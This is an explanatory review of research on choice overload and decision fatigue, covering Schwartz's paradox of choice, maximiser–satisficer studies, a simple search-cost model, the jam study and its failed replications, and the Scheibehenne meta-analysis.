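# Choice overload and decision fatigue as explanations for worse decisions

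## What choice overload and decision fatigue claim

Psychologists, economists and journalists offer choice overload and decision fatigue as explanations for poor decisions. Choice overload is a worse outcome that results from enlarging the choice set, the options a person can choose from in one decision. Decision fatigue is a decline in the effort or quality of decisions that results from having made many decisions before, even if each involved few options.

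*On the advantages and disadvantages of choice* (Misuraca, Nixon and colleagues, 2024) cites a count of 120 kinds of pasta sauce in a common Western grocery store. A shopper who would happily have bought one of six sauces might, when faced with 120, buy none, or buy one and later wonder about the others. Either would be choice overload, even if this were the shopper's first decision of the day.

Now take a nurse on 1177, the Swedish telephone advice line that Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025) studied in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*. The nurse listens to a caller and rates the urgency of the problem on a five-level scale. There are five levels on the first call and five on the fortieth. If the ratings become careless late in the shift, the number of options cannot be the reason, and decision fatigue might be. (The title gives away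 that Andersson and colleagues did not find it.)

Ordering a made-to-measure suit or a new car could involve both choice overload and decision fatigue, because the buyer chooses a series of features, some from long menus and some from short ones. In three field experiments, Levav, Heitmann and colleagues (2010, *Order in Product Customization Decisions*) changed only the order of the features. The order affected how often buyers accepted the default, the firm's preset option, and therefore the price of the car. An earlier conference paper with the same title (2008) attributes the effect to mental depletion that grows with both the number of decisions made and the number of options in each. But all the buyers went through the same menus, so the experiments cannot show how much of the effect came from long menus and how much from the long sequence. To separate the two, a researcher would have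 to hold one fixed, for instance by giving people the same menu early and late in the sequence.

Published work sometimes treats the two ideas as the same. Brasington, Beckett and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Decision Fatigue on Food Choices*, write that decision fatigue is "sometimes known as" choice overload. This is a mistake, and it matters in practice because the two problems call for different remedies. A shop might cut its range to 20 sauces to reduce choice overload, but that would not help a nurse on the fortieth call, who might need an extra tea break instead.

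Both claims are also narrower than they sound. Choice overload is about having too many options, not about having a choice at all. Experiments on it compare a small set of options with a large one. In the studies that Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd (2010) collected in *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?*, the small sets averaged about 7 options and the large sets about 34. Nobody has defined exactly how many is too many. Misuraca and colleagues describe a 1978 experiment that instead compared some choice with none. Students who picked a puzzle from six were more motivated and did better than students who were assigned one.

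Decision fatigue comes from making earlier decisions, so a doctor who slept badly and prescribes carelessly to the first patient of the morning does not have it. Maier, Powell and colleagues (2025) reviewed 82 studies in *Systematic review of the effects of decision fatigue in healthcare professionals* and found that researchers defined the concept inconsistently and measured it poorly. They describe it as a tendency to make less effortful decisions as the mental burden of earlier ones builds up. By that definition, the later decisions need not be worse.

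The psychologist Barry Schwartz is the best-known advocate of the idea that more choice can leave people less happy, which he calls "the paradox of choice". The psychologist Roy Baumeister is the main figure behind ego depletion, the hypothesis that using self-control on one task impairs self-control on the next. Many writers take ego depletion to be the cause of decision fatigue. The behavioural economist Dan Ariely later contributed to this work and popularised it, but he originated neither idea.

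### The freedom to ignore an option

Choice overload conflicts with a standard expectation in economics, that an extra option cannot hurt a person who is free to ignore it. Schwartz, Ward and colleagues (2002), in *Maximizing Versus Satisficing*, illustrate the expectation with someone who is hesitating between two CD players and discovers a third. The third may be just what the person wants. If it isn't, the person can go back to comparing the first two, or can ignore the third from the start.

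Put formally, let $u(x)$ be how much the person values option $x$, and let the large set $L$ contain everything in the small set $S$. Then

$$\max_{x \in L} u(x) \;\ge\; \max_{x \in S} u(x)$$

because whatever was best in $S$ is still there in $L$.

Theories of choice often also assume regularity, which means that adding an option to a set never makes people more likely to pick one of the options already in it. Buying nothing counts as an option, so if 40 in 100 shoppers walk away from a shelf of six sauces, no more than 40 in 100 should walk away once the shop adds more sauces to those six. Scheibehenne and colleagues point out that choice overload, if real, breaks this rule.

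Choice overload would not contradict the inequality, which is true by arithmetic but concerns only the best option available. It leaves out the work of finding that option and how the person feels afterwards. Nobody can tell that a third CD player is worth ignoring without at least glancing at it. Evidence of choice overload would therefore mean that ignoring options takes more effort than the principle assumes.

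Decision fatigue involves no extra options, so it is consistent with the principle. It conflicts instead with the expectation that a person facing the same options will choose the same way whatever decisions came before, unless those decisions taught the person something relevant. Under this expectation, the order of the features should not have affected what the suit and car buyers chose or were willing to pay.

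### What counts as a worse decision

Researchers judge whether a decision is worse by indirect signs, because they can't observe it directly. In experiments on choice overload, the usual signs are choice deferral, where the person puts the choice off or picks nothing, and lower satisfaction with the option chosen. Most of the experiments that Scheibehenne and colleagues collected used one of these. Some researchers instead ask about regret or confidence, or test whether people will later swap their choice for another. It is harder to show that someone chose a worse option, because that requires a standard independent of the chooser's opinion, such as a salary or a correct diagnosis.

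Studies of decision fatigue often look at how much people rely on defaults. A default is usually the outcome of doing nothing or taking the preset option, but Andersson and colleagues used a looser version, the "personal default", meaning the urgency level a given nurse assigns most often. Another sign of decision fatigue is greater caution. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* (2026) cites a report that nurses decided more conservatively as they made more decisions and went longer without a break. A further sign is inconsistency, where the same person judges similar cases differently depending on when they come up.

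None of these is bad in itself. Taking a default is a poor decision only if the default is a poor option for that person. Leaving without pasta sauce is sensible if none of it was worth the money. A nurse who rates a doubtful call as urgent has made the safe choice for that caller, though others in the queue may wait longer as a result.

People can also choose better by one measure and worse by another. *Doing Better but Feeling Worse* (Iyengar, Wells and Schwartz, 2006) followed students from 11 colleges and universities through a year of job hunting. At the start, 548 of them completed a questionnaire measuring how far they were maximisers, who look for the best option, rather than satisficers, who take the first option that is good enough. Among those with jobs by the following May, maximisers had accepted average salaries of $44,515, against $37,085 for satisficers. But the maximisers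 were less satisfied with their offers (7.02 against 7.58 on a nine-point scale) and had felt worse throughout the search.

People judge what they got partly against what they hoped for and what they passed up, and a long search for the best raises their hopes and adds to the options they pass up. The students who were less satisfied also tended to fantasise about other jobs and to wish they had pursued more options.

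The study has limits, some of which Iyengar and colleagues list. Salary is only one part of a good job, and the students rated their satisfaction before they had started work. Nobody assigned them to be maximisers, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, although the gap remained after adjustment for grades and university rank. A later paper, *Maximizing as a predictor of job satisfaction and performance* (2013), reports that maximising predicts those two outcomes rather weakly compared with the traditional predictors. The job study also does not test choice overload, since nobody varied the number of options, but it does show that a better choice does not always leave the chooser more satisfied.

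In *Digital Nudging towards Acceptance of Defaults in Product Configuration* (2021), Figl, Zollitsch and Lehrer had 596 people configure a product online. Those who began with the long menus accepted more defaults, but they also found choosing easier and were more satisfied with the result, probably because the last few decisions were easy and shaped their impression of the whole task. A researcher who counted only defaults would conclude that this order wore people out, even though they reported a better experience.

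By contrast, Chernev, Bockenholt and Goodman (2015), in *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload*, conclude that researchers can use four equally powerful measures interchangeably: satisfaction or confidence, regret, deferral and switching. The disagreement is smaller than it seems, because all four measure how people feel about their choice or whether they commit to it. In the job study and the online experiment, the measures that diverged from satisfaction were the quality of the choice and default-taking, which are not among the four.

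### Reading the evidence

Dollars and points on a satisfaction scale cannot be compared directly, so researchers convert differences in each into an effect size. The usual one in this field is Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individuals spread around the average. In the job study, salaries had a standard deviation of about $13,450, so the maximisers' lead of $7,430 gives a d of about 0.55. Satisfaction ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.67 points, so the maximisers' deficit of 0.56 points gives a d of about 0.34. The maximisers' advantage in pay was therefore larger than their disadvantage in satisfaction. A d of 0.34 is also easy to miss when comparing individuals. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen satisficer would be more satisfied than a randomly chosen maximiser about 59 times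 in 100.

Any such figure depends partly on chance, because a different sample of people would have given a different one. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range. If researchers repeated a study many times and computed the range each time, about 95% of the ranges would contain the true value. The comparisons in Scheibehenne and colleagues' collection had 80 participants on average. With 40 people in each group, a d of 0.34 has an interval from roughly −0.10 to 0.78, so the true effect could be zero or large. With 1,000 in each group, the interval would run from 0.25 to 0.43.

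One remedy for small samples is a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies. Scheibehenne and colleagues converted the results of 50 experiments, with 5,036 participants in total, into d values and averaged them. They also checked how much the results varied and whether any moderator (a condition that strengthens, weakens or reverses an effect) could explain the variation.

Journals tend to publish striking results rather than dull ones. This publication bias makes effects look larger than they are when published studies are pooled into an average. Scheibehenne and colleagues tried to counter it by appealing for unpublished work, and ended up with 16 unpublished manuscripts and 13 journal articles.

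Bias can also affect a single study. If nurses' calls became shorter over a shift, that could mean tired nurses gather less information, but longer calls could mean they need more time to gather it. As Andersson and colleagues observe, either change would be easy to describe as decision fatigue, so a researcher who sees the data first can pick whichever explanation fits. Preregistration prevents this because researchers publicly commit to their hypotheses and analysis before they see the data. Andersson and colleagues also wrote a Registered Report, for which a journal reviews the plan and accepts it in principle before the results are known. They left call length out of their main tests because they could not predict whether decision fatigue would make calls shorter or longer.

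Finally, it matters whether the evidence comes from an experiment. In an experiment, the researcher randomly assigns people to get six options or thirty, so apart from the options the groups differ only by chance. In observational data, the groups may differ in other ways too. Misuraca and colleagues describe the records of some 800,000 employees whose workplace retirement plans offered between 2 and 59 funds. The more funds a plan offered, the fewer employees joined. Choice overload could explain this, but the pattern could be the same if firms that offered more funds also paid differently or explained their plans badly.

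Evidence on decision fatigue has a similar problem. If a clinic books its complicated patients for the afternoon, its doctors will decide differently then even if they aren't tired. The Swedish advice line is unusual because callers at any given moment reach a nurse more or less at random. Its morning and afternoon shifts also overlap, so for a while nurses who have been at work for hours take the same kinds of calls as nurses who have just arrived. Andersson and colleagues call this part of their design quasi-experimental because the shift schedule came close to random assignment, although nobody deliberately randomized it.

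## How extra options could leave a chooser worse off

A person who is free to ignore an extra option can be worse off for having it only if ignoring it is harder than it sounds, or if it changes how the person feels about the other options. Schwartz argues in *The Paradox of Choice* (2004) that both happen. The book opens with his attempt to buy jeans in a shop that offered slim, easy, relaxed, baggy and extra baggy cuts. He tried on every cut, and a purchase that used to take five minutes became long and anxious. The jeans turned out fine. Like this example, most of the argument concerns how choosing feels rather than what people end up with.

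### From more options to more regret

Extra options give a chooser more to compare. Schwartz imagines a woman, Angela, who has nearly finished comparing northern California and Cape Cod for her summer holiday when a friend suggests a cottage in Vermont, near several people she knows. She hadn't considered seeing friends, so she now has to compare the first two places on that as well. Vermont's cool, clear weather also makes her rate Cape Cod's lower. Schwartz argues that as options multiply, decisions take more effort and mistakes become more likely, until people stop comparing and just pick something.

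Misuraca and colleagues give a more specific reason: people can hold only about seven items in working memory at once. That would explain why comparing 24 jars of sauce in one's head is hard. But a shopper can also walk along the shelf holding the best jar so far, which requires remembering only that one.

Choosing one option also means giving up the attractions of the others. Economists call this an opportunity cost, and in standard economics only the best rejected alternative counts, because the chooser could have had only one of them. If someone goes out to dinner instead of to a film, a jazz club or a ball game, and the film was their second choice, they have given up only the film. Schwartz thinks the diner misses something about all three, because the film would have been the most stimulating, the jazz the most relaxing and the ball game the best way to let off steam. More options would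 then give the diner more to miss and make the dinner less satisfying.

Some of the studies he describes fit this. People put a lower price on a magazine subscription or a videotape when they valued it alongside others than when they valued it alone. In another study, researchers asked people to imagine a one-day sale with a popular Sony CD player at $99. With only that offer, 66% said they would buy it and 34% said they would wait. When the sale also included a top-of-the-range Aiwa at $169, 27% chose each player and 46% said they would wait. Adding an option made waiting more popular, which breaks the regularity rule.

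But two CD players are not too many to choose from. When the second player was an inferior Aiwa at its full price of $105, 73% said they would buy the Sony, slightly more than when it was the only player offered. A hard trade-off between price and quality put people off, so on this evidence a large set of options does harm only if it brings more hard trade-offs.

A larger selection also raises expectations. On holiday in a small Oregon town, Schwartz bought wine from a grocery that stocked about a dozen bottles. The wine wasn't very good, but he was satisfied because he hadn't expected much. He writes that wine of the same quality from a shop with hundreds of bottles would have sorely disappointed him.

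Regret, in his account, is strongest when people are responsible for an outcome and can easily imagine a better one. A long queue at a bank with one open window is annoying, but the customer has nothing to regret. If there are two long queues, the customer may regret joining the wrong one. People can also feel regret in advance, and put off buying a house because a better one might come up next week.

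Disappointment with a choice made from many options can easily turn into self-blame. When Schwartz lived near a video shop with a poor selection, nobody seriously held a dull film against him. After he moved to within three blocks of a shop that stocked everything, a dull film reflected on his taste. He suggests that such failures, repeated over many decisions, have contributed to rising rates of clinical depression in rich countries. This is the most speculative part of the book, because it relies heavily on trends that coincided over decades when much else changed.

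### A poorer pick or a less happy chooser

Of these steps, only the extra comparison work leads directly to a worse choice. Someone with too many pension funds to read about may overlook the fees or take the first fund on the list. Raised expectations, regret afterwards and self-blame make people feel worse about what they chose, even if it was the best option. Anticipated regret leads people to put off choosing, which is harmless if they are only browsing but matters if they need a house.

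The attractive features of options people turn down mostly spoil their enjoyment of the one they chose, but Schwartz argues that these features can also affect which option they choose. Trade-offs are unpleasant, and unpleasant feelings narrow people's attention to one or two features of a complicated decision. Part of his evidence is that a small gift of candy made medical residents faster and more accurate at diagnosis. This supports the idea that mood affects decisions, but it doesn't show whether having many options worsens anyone's mood enough to matter.

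Schwartz also thinks that a larger set makes people feel they must justify their choice, and that justifying it can lead them to choose worse. In one experiment, students rated five posters, two of them fine art and three of them captioned cartoons or animal photographs. Half the students first wrote down why they liked or disliked each one. They were more likely than the others to take home a funny poster, perhaps because it is easier to explain why a cartoon is funny than why a van Gogh is beautiful. Several weeks later, they were less satisfied with their posters and less likely to have them on the wall, so they do seem to have chosen worse by their own standards. But everyone chose from the same five posters, so the experiment is evidence about giving reasons, and Schwartz himself added the link to the number of options.

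He concludes overall that unlimited choice gives people better results that they feel worse about. That is slightly at odds with the claim about mistakes, though both could be true, since a bigger range may contain something so much better that people gain even if they search it badly. He also holds that people's feelings about a decision are what matter to them most of the time. That seems right for a holiday, but with a pension fund the money matters more than the pleasure of having chosen well, so of the steps in his argument, mainly the one about the effort of comparing options still applies.

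### What a search costs

A small model gives an idea of how much harm that work could do by itself. Suppose each option has a value between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely and unrelated to the values of the other options. The chooser learns an option's value only by inspecting it, which takes time worth 0.01 on the same scale. If the best imaginable sauce is worth $10 to a shopper and the worst is worth nothing, looking at one jar takes ten cents' worth of time.

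Take first a person who inspects all $n$ options and picks the best. On average, $n$ random values divide the line from 0 to 1 into $n+1$ equal gaps, and the best value is one gap below the top, at $n/(n+1)$. After subtracting the cost of looking, the person is left with

$$\frac{n}{n+1} - 0.01n$$

This comes to about 0.80 for 6 options, 0.81 for 9 and 0.72 for 24. It peaks at 9 options because the ninth raises the expected value of the best option by 1/90, slightly more than the 0.01 deducted for inspecting it, while the tenth raises that value by only 1/110.

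The loss from having 24 options instead of six comes entirely from inspecting all 24, though it looks like choice overload. A person who looks at any nine of the 24 and ignores the rest gets 0.81, which is no worse than what someone gets by inspecting all six in the small set.

It is better still to stop when something good turns up. Suppose the best option so far is worth $t$. The next one has a chance of $1-t$ of being better, and if it is better, the average improvement is $(1-t)/2$. Another look is worth its cost until

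$$\frac{(1-t)^2}{2} = 0.01, \quad \text{so} \quad t = 1 - \sqrt{0.02} \approx 0.86$$

About one option in seven is better than 0.86, so when options are plentiful, a chooser inspects about seven on average to find one. The option found is worth 0.93 on average, halfway between 0.86 and 1, and subtracting 0.07 for the inspections leaves the chooser with 0.86. Someone who runs out of options before finding one that good can go back and take the best of those they saw. The table gives the average value of the pick after subtracting for inspections.

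| Number of options | Inspect all and take the best | Stop at the first above 0.86 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| 9 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| 24 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| 120 | −0.21 | 0.86 |

For a shopper who inspects all 120 pasta sauces, the effort of looking outweighs the value of even the best possible sauce. A shopper who stops at the first sauce worth more than 0.86, on a scale from 0 to 1, does better with 24 sauces than with six, because about 40% of the time none of the six is that good. This shopper does no worse with 120 sauces than with 24.

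A large set therefore harms the chooser only if there is a problem besides the time and effort of evaluating options. The chooser may have to inspect every option, like a manager whose employer requires a fair reading of all 24 job applications. Alternatively, the chooser may be free to stop looking but fail to do so, or may judge the result against higher expectations.

The model also gives a rough estimate of how strong the effect of expectations would have to be. The person who stops early gets a pick worth 0.85 on average from six options and 0.93 from 24, while the best option is worth 0.86 on average among six and 0.96 among 24. The pick therefore falls short of the best by less than 0.01 with six options and by about 0.03 with 24. Someone who minds the shortfall could feel worse with 24 options despite having a better pick. But they would have to give the shortfall about 1.7 times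 the weight they give to the value of the pick minus the cost of finding it, and they would have to mind missing an option they never saw.

In practice, a chooser can rarely tell exactly what an option is worth from one look, and the work can grow faster than the number of options. Comparing every possible pair, for instance, takes 15 comparisons for six options and 276 for 24. Inspecting everything then takes more work, but the chooser also has a stronger reason to stop early.

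### Settling for good enough

In the 1950s, the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon introduced the idea of satisficing, which means setting a threshold of acceptability and choosing the first option that meets it. He argued that people can almost never find the best option in real life, because the world is too complicated and their capacity to process information is too limited. A satisficer who later happens on something better can switch to it, and Schwartz and colleagues point out that satisficers may in this way move towards the best option without ever aiming for it.

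The threshold can be high, and in the model it rules out six of every seven options. According to Schwartz, Simon suggested that satisficing is the maximising strategy once people count the time, money and anguish it takes to learn about all the options. This holds in the model, where no other search rule does better on average.

To reach 0.86, a chooser must know exactly how the values are spread and how much to deduct for each inspection. People seldom know either, which was much of Simon's point, but a rough threshold works nearly as well. When options are plentiful, a person who stops at the first one above 0.7 ends up with 0.82 after deductions. Even a threshold of 0.5 leaves 0.73, about the same as inspecting all 24 options in the large set.

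Setting the threshold too high is riskier than setting it too low. A threshold of 0.95 takes 20 inspections on average and leaves a net value of about 0.78, while a threshold of 0.99 takes 100 inspections and leaves nothing. A satisficer with standards this high is effectively a maximiser.

### Do maximisers feel worse?

If this account is right, extra options should trouble maximisers much more than satisficers. Schwartz and colleagues wrote a questionnaire, the Maximization Scale, to tell the two apart. People rate from 1 to 7 how much they agree with each of 13 statements. One is "I never settle for second best", and another is about flicking through television channels while trying to watch a programme. The 1,747 people who completed the questionnaire were four groups of students, a group of health professionals (mostly nurses), people at a railway station and people waiting for jury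 duty.

People who scored higher on maximising were more prone to regret, with a correlation of 0.52. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no straight-line relationship.) They were also more depressed (0.34) and less happy (−0.25). The link with happiness is small, as differences in maximising account for about 6% of the variation in happiness. That correlation ranged from −0.10 to −0.34 in the separate groups.

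The correlation between maximising and regret scores is 0.52, which is too weak to support Schwartz's claim in the book that almost everyone who scores high on maximising also scores high on regret. If both sets of scores followed bell curves, nearly a quarter of the people in the top quarter for maximising would score below average on regret.

In one of three follow-ups, Schwartz and colleagues asked 401 of the students to recall something they had recently bought for about $5 or $500. Maximisers remembered considering more products and taking longer to decide, and they felt less positive about the purchase. These links were weak, but they remained after the researchers adjusted for the students' general happiness.

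The next experiment examined comparison with other people, since someone who wants the best may need to see what others have. Fifty-four students solved anagrams beside an accomplice of the researchers, who worked either about twice or about half as fast as they did. With a fast partner, maximisers lowered their rating of their own ability by 1.71 points on a seven-point scale, and satisficers lowered theirs by 0.79. The partner's speed had a statistically significant effect on maximisers' ratings but not on satisficers'. However, the difference between maximisers and satisficers who had a fast partner was not statistically significant, so it could be due to chance.

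The last study tried to produce regret. Each of 84 students repeatedly proposed how to split a sum of $8 to $15 with a computer that imitated another player. If the computer rejected the offer, neither side got anything. In one version of the game, students also learned the lowest offer the computer would have accepted, so they could regret offering too much. Maximisers were less satisfied than satisficers overall. Schwartz and colleagues expected the gap to be wider in the version designed to cause regret, but it was not. They suggest that maximisers protected themselves by offering less. Maximisers did offer under half the money on 48% of rounds in that version, against 36% in the other. Even if they are right, the experiment provides no evidence that regret makes maximisers less satisfied. None of the four studies varied the number of options.

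The job-hunting study by Iyengar and colleagues has the advantage of following a real and important decision. Maximisers found better-paid jobs than satisficers but were less satisfied with them. At universities outside the top 15, the median maximiser planned to apply for 20 jobs and the median satisficer for 10. But maximisers did not receive significantly more interviews or offers, so there is little sign that having more offers to choose from made them less satisfied.

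The students who maximised seem to have been bothered by jobs they had only imagined or had not pursued. When Iyengar and colleagues took account of how much students fantasised about other jobs and wished they had pursued more options, the link between maximising and dissatisfaction fell by half and was no longer significant. This is much more consistent with people missing the attractions of options they did not take than with people having too many options to manage.

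The study began with 548 students, but only 56% of them answered the final survey, and not all of those had accepted a job. Judging by the reported statistics, the analyses of salary and satisfaction included roughly 125 people.

### What the questionnaire measures

Critics object that the Maximization Scale measures more than a wish for the best. One item, "Renting videos is really difficult", describes trouble choosing, and another, about often fantasising about a very different life, sounds like dissatisfaction. Unhappy people may well agree with such statements whatever their standards, so the scale could make maximisers look unhappy even if wanting the best did no harm.

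Schwartz and colleagues' published correlations between each item and the rest of the scale give this objection some support. The two lowest, 0.20 and 0.25, are for the statements that come closest to the definition of a maximiser, which are about having the highest standards for oneself and never settling for second best. The item about trouble with renting videos has the joint highest, at 0.46.

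One group of critics defined maximising as seeking only the best and refusing to settle for less. They wrote an alternative questionnaire based on this definition and concluded that maximisers may not be so unhappy after all.

Schwartz and colleagues had already asked eleven advanced students who didn't know the hypotheses to sort the items under maximising or regret, and a majority put every item on the scale under maximising. But with only those two headings, the students couldn't mark an item as being about difficulty. Scores were also fairly stable, which suggests that the scale measures something lasting. When 102 students took it four times over nine months, their later scores correlated between 0.73 and 0.82 with their first.

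Schwartz and colleagues also checked whether they had simply measured perfectionism. In the railway station group, maximisers tended to be perfectionists, but perfectionists were not less happy, so the researchers concluded that the two traits are distinct. A critic could take the same result to suggest that high standards are harmless and that the unhappiness comes from the scale's other items.

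*On the meaning and measurement of maximization*, a later paper in the dispute, defines maximisation as the goal of making the best choice. It still treats maximisation as one of the traits that may make some people more prone to the drawbacks of having many options. Under this definition, difficulty choosing and regret are possible results of maximising. A questionnaire that counts them as part of maximising can't be used to test whether maximising causes them.

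The job study has a similar problem. Iyengar and colleagues used 11 of the scale's items and separately asked students how often they fantasised about jobs quite different from the ones they were pursuing. This question is very close to the scale's item about fantasising about a different life. If the 11 included that item, part of the link between maximising and fantasising comes from asking nearly the same question twice.

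### Correlation and cause

Even a perfect questionnaire would not show whether maximising makes people unhappy. Unhappy people may keep searching because nothing they find pleases them, or something else, such as anxiety, may make people both search harder and feel worse. Schwartz says his studies do not show that maximising causes unhappiness, though he believes it plays a part.

The job study shows how hard it is to tell why maximisers feel worse. They already felt worse in the first survey, when students were beginning to look for work, averaging 5.54 on a nine-point scale of negative feelings against 4.81 for satisficers. They had not yet accepted a job, so they can't have been reacting to the one they chose. They may have been gloomier to begin with, or the search may already have been wearing them down.

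Iyengar and colleagues adjusted for these early feelings and found that fantasising about other jobs and wishing for more options still predicted dissatisfaction. That makes general gloom a less likely explanation, but the researchers could adjust only for what they measured.

Regret raises the same difficulty. When Schwartz and colleagues controlled for regret, the link between maximising and happiness shrank from −0.25 to −0.08. This would happen if maximising led to regret and regret led to unhappiness, but it could also happen if unhappy people were more inclined to regret things and regretful people searched harder to avoid regret. The researchers advise caution because regret overlaps heavily with depression and unhappiness, and because they did not manipulate regret in the surveys.

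Researchers could test this better with an experiment that randomly assigns some people to look for the best option and others to stop at the first acceptable one, then gives half of each group a short menu and half a long one. If Schwartz is right, the long menu should harm mainly the people looking for the best option.

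## What experiments on the number of options have found

Most experiments on choice overload vary only the number of options and let people choose however they like. The best known are three that the psychologists Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper published in 2000. One of these, which used jars of jam, is so popular that Collins (2014), in *Not the jam study again*, recalled at least three mentions of it at a single behavioural science event.

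### Jams, essays and chocolates

On two Saturdays, Iyengar and Lepper set up a tasting table at the entrance of an upmarket grocery store. The table held either six or 24 exotic jams, and they switched between the two displays every hour. Shoppers who stopped could taste as many jams as they liked and received a coupon for $1 off any jam of that brand.

About 60% of passers-by stopped at the large display, compared with 40% at the small one. But 4 of the 145 people who stopped at the large display (3%) bought a jar, compared with 31 of the 104 who stopped at the small one (30%).

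These last two percentages count only people who stopped at a display. For every 100 passers-by, including those who didn't stop, the small display led to about 11.9 purchases and the large one to about 1.7. The difference is about sevenfold, compared with nearly elevenfold among those who stopped.

The large display may have drawn in people who were merely curious, but that would explain only part of the gap in purchases. Suppose the 40 in 100 shoppers who would have stopped for six jams also stopped for 24 and bought just as often, while the extra 20 bought nothing. Then 12 of the 60 people who stopped, or 20%, would have bought a jar. The actual figure was 3%.

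A more serious weakness is that Iyengar and Lepper assigned displays to hours rather than to individual shoppers. Shoppers who come in during the same hour see the same crowd around the table, so 249 of them provide less evidence than 249 shoppers assigned individually.

In the second study, 193 students on a psychology course could earn extra credit by writing a short essay. Some received a list of six topics and others a list of 30. With the short list, 74% wrote an essay, compared with 60% with the long one, and the essays from the short list were better. The difference in essay quality is one of the few results in the field that concern how well people did something rather than how they felt about it. The comparison covers only students who submitted an essay, but if the long list put off the least keen students, the remaining essays should have been better.

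In the third study, people in a laboratory chose a chocolate from either six or 30. Those who had 30 enjoyed choosing more, but they also found it harder and more frustrating. They were less satisfied with the chocolate they picked, rating it 5.5 on a seven-point scale, against 6.3 for those who had six. At the end, everyone could take their payment in money or as a box of chocolates. Of the people who had chosen from 30, 12% took the chocolates, compared with 48% of those who had chosen from six.

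Scheibehenne and colleagues later calculated a d of 0.77 for the jams and 0.88 for the chocolates, where a positive number means that people did worse with the larger set. Both are more than twice the gap in satisfaction between maximisers and satisficers in the job-hunting study. But the chocolate figure comes from only 67 people, and both studies used exotic products to keep people from picking an old favourite, which many ordinary shoppers do.

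### Attempts to repeat the results

Scheibehenne repeated the jam study in an upmarket German supermarket, also with displays of six and 24 jams. The study included 504 people, about twice as many as the original, and found an effect size (d) of 0.02. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.15 to 0.20, compared with about 0.5 to 1.0 for the original. Chance in sampling shoppers is very unlikely to explain a difference that large.

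Greifeneder offered 80 people either six or 30 exotic chocolates and found no significant difference (d = −0.20). Scheibehenne used the same set sizes in a jelly bean experiment with 66 people and also found no significant difference (d = −0.27). Both experiments were small, but both estimates favoured the larger set. The upper limits of their confidence intervals were a little over 0.2, below the lower limit of 0.4 for the original chocolate study.

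The two of them then ran another series of experiments with Peter Todd. Jarrett (2009), in *Is less always more?*, reports that it had 598 participants choosing among restaurants, charities and music downloads. Six of the seven comparisons slightly favoured the larger set. The team did find choice overload when people knew they would have to justify their choice.

No repeat matches the original experiment exactly, and the German researchers listed several differences, including culture and small changes in procedure. Culture seems unlikely to explain the different results, because closely matched experiments in Germany and the United States gave similar results. Some other detail may have mattered, but as Collins argues, if small changes in design can make the effect disappear, it is rash to generalise from the original shop to other shops, let alone to pensions.

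*Reconciling the Paradoxical Findings of Choice Overload Through an Analytical Lens* (Zhang and Xu, 2021) describes a 2017 experiment in which 611 people chose from a web page showing 12, 24, 40, 50, 60 or 72 chocolates. Average satisfaction was highest somewhere between 24 and 50 chocolates, but standard tests found no significant choice overload.

If large ranges regularly put customers off, shops could sell more by stocking less. Scheibehenne and colleagues reviewed studies of real sales and found some cases of this, but in many others sales fell or stayed the same when a shop cut its range. A larger range may also bring more people in while making each of them less likely to buy, as happened with the jam display. Sales figures combine these two effects, so psychologists need to separate them to find out whether choosing has become harder.

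### An average close to zero

Scheibehenne and colleagues combined most of these results in their meta-analysis. They included only randomised experiments in which people made a real or imagined choice from a smaller or larger set. Some of the 50 experiments had several conditions, for example with and without time pressure, so the analysis covered 63 comparisons. It included the jam and chocolate studies but not the essay study.

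The average d was 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.12. Even if the true average were 0.12, and results followed bell curves, a random person choosing from the small set would do better than a random person choosing from the large set only about 53% of the time.

An average effect of zero could mean that the number of options makes no difference in any situation. It could also mean that having more options does harm in some situations and good in others, so that the effects cancel out.

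In one of the experiments in the collection, by the marketing researcher Alexander Chernev, people chose from either four or 16 chocolates, and some of them had a clear idea of their ideal chocolate beforehand. The larger set harmed those without an ideal (d = 0.72) and helped those with one (d = −0.36). The average of these two effects is 0.18, which doesn't match the effect on either group.

We can tell the two possibilities apart by looking at how widely the results vary. Even if the number of options never mattered, d would vary between experiments by chance, with a standard deviation of about 0.22 if each experiment had 80 people. The actual results varied more than this, and Scheibehenne and colleagues estimated that about 68% of the variation reflected real differences between experiments.

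They estimated the standard deviation of the true effects at about 0.35. If those effects follow a bell curve centered on 0.02, the larger set has a harmful effect larger than 0.2 in about 30% of situations like those tested and a beneficial effect larger than 0.2 in about 26%.

But much of the variation comes from a few experiments. When Scheibehenne and colleagues removed the six highest and six lowest results, the average was 0.001 and the share of variation beyond chance fell from 68% to 22%. Some of that drop was inevitable, because removing extreme results always makes the rest look more alike.

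The jam and chocolate studies are both among the six highest, so the field's two most famous results are also among its least typical. Three of the six lowest come from two researchers who measured how many jelly beans people took. People took more from larger assortments when the jelly beans were neatly organised. The meta-analysis counts this as a benefit of choice, which is debatable.

Scheibehenne and colleagues then looked for moderators. People who already had clear preferences or expertise did better with more options. It made no detectable difference whether the choice was real or imagined, whether the experiment took place in the United States, or whether the researchers measured satisfaction or the decision to choose. The size of the large set made no detectable difference either, whether the team fitted a straight line or a curve, and the curve accounted for only 2% of the variation.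 This counts against the simplest version of choice overload, in which 60 options should do more harm than 20.

Journal articles reported d values about 0.27 higher than unpublished manuscripts did, after adjustment for the other moderators. More recent experiments also found less harm from having more options, with d falling by about 0.05 per year. Both patterns would appear if striking early results were easy to publish and less striking ones followed later.

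A group of results with d of 0.2 or more was also slightly separate from the rest, and most of these came from journal articles. This could be another sign of publication bias, or overload could occur in some situations and not in others. When the researchers split the results at 0.2, the variation within each half was no greater than expected by chance. But they chose that cutoff after seeing the data, and splitting results by size is bound to produce two fairly uniform groups.

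### The dispute over the average

Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman (2010), in *Commentary on Scheibehenne, Greifeneder, and Todd Choice Overload*, objected that choice overload has several causes, so a single average across all conditions is not very informative. Many experiments include one condition meant to produce overload and another meant to produce the opposite, as Chernev's own chocolate experiment did, and averaging the two together hides both effects. Chernev and his colleagues thought the interesting question was when overload occurs rather than whether it does, because earlier research had documented it many times.

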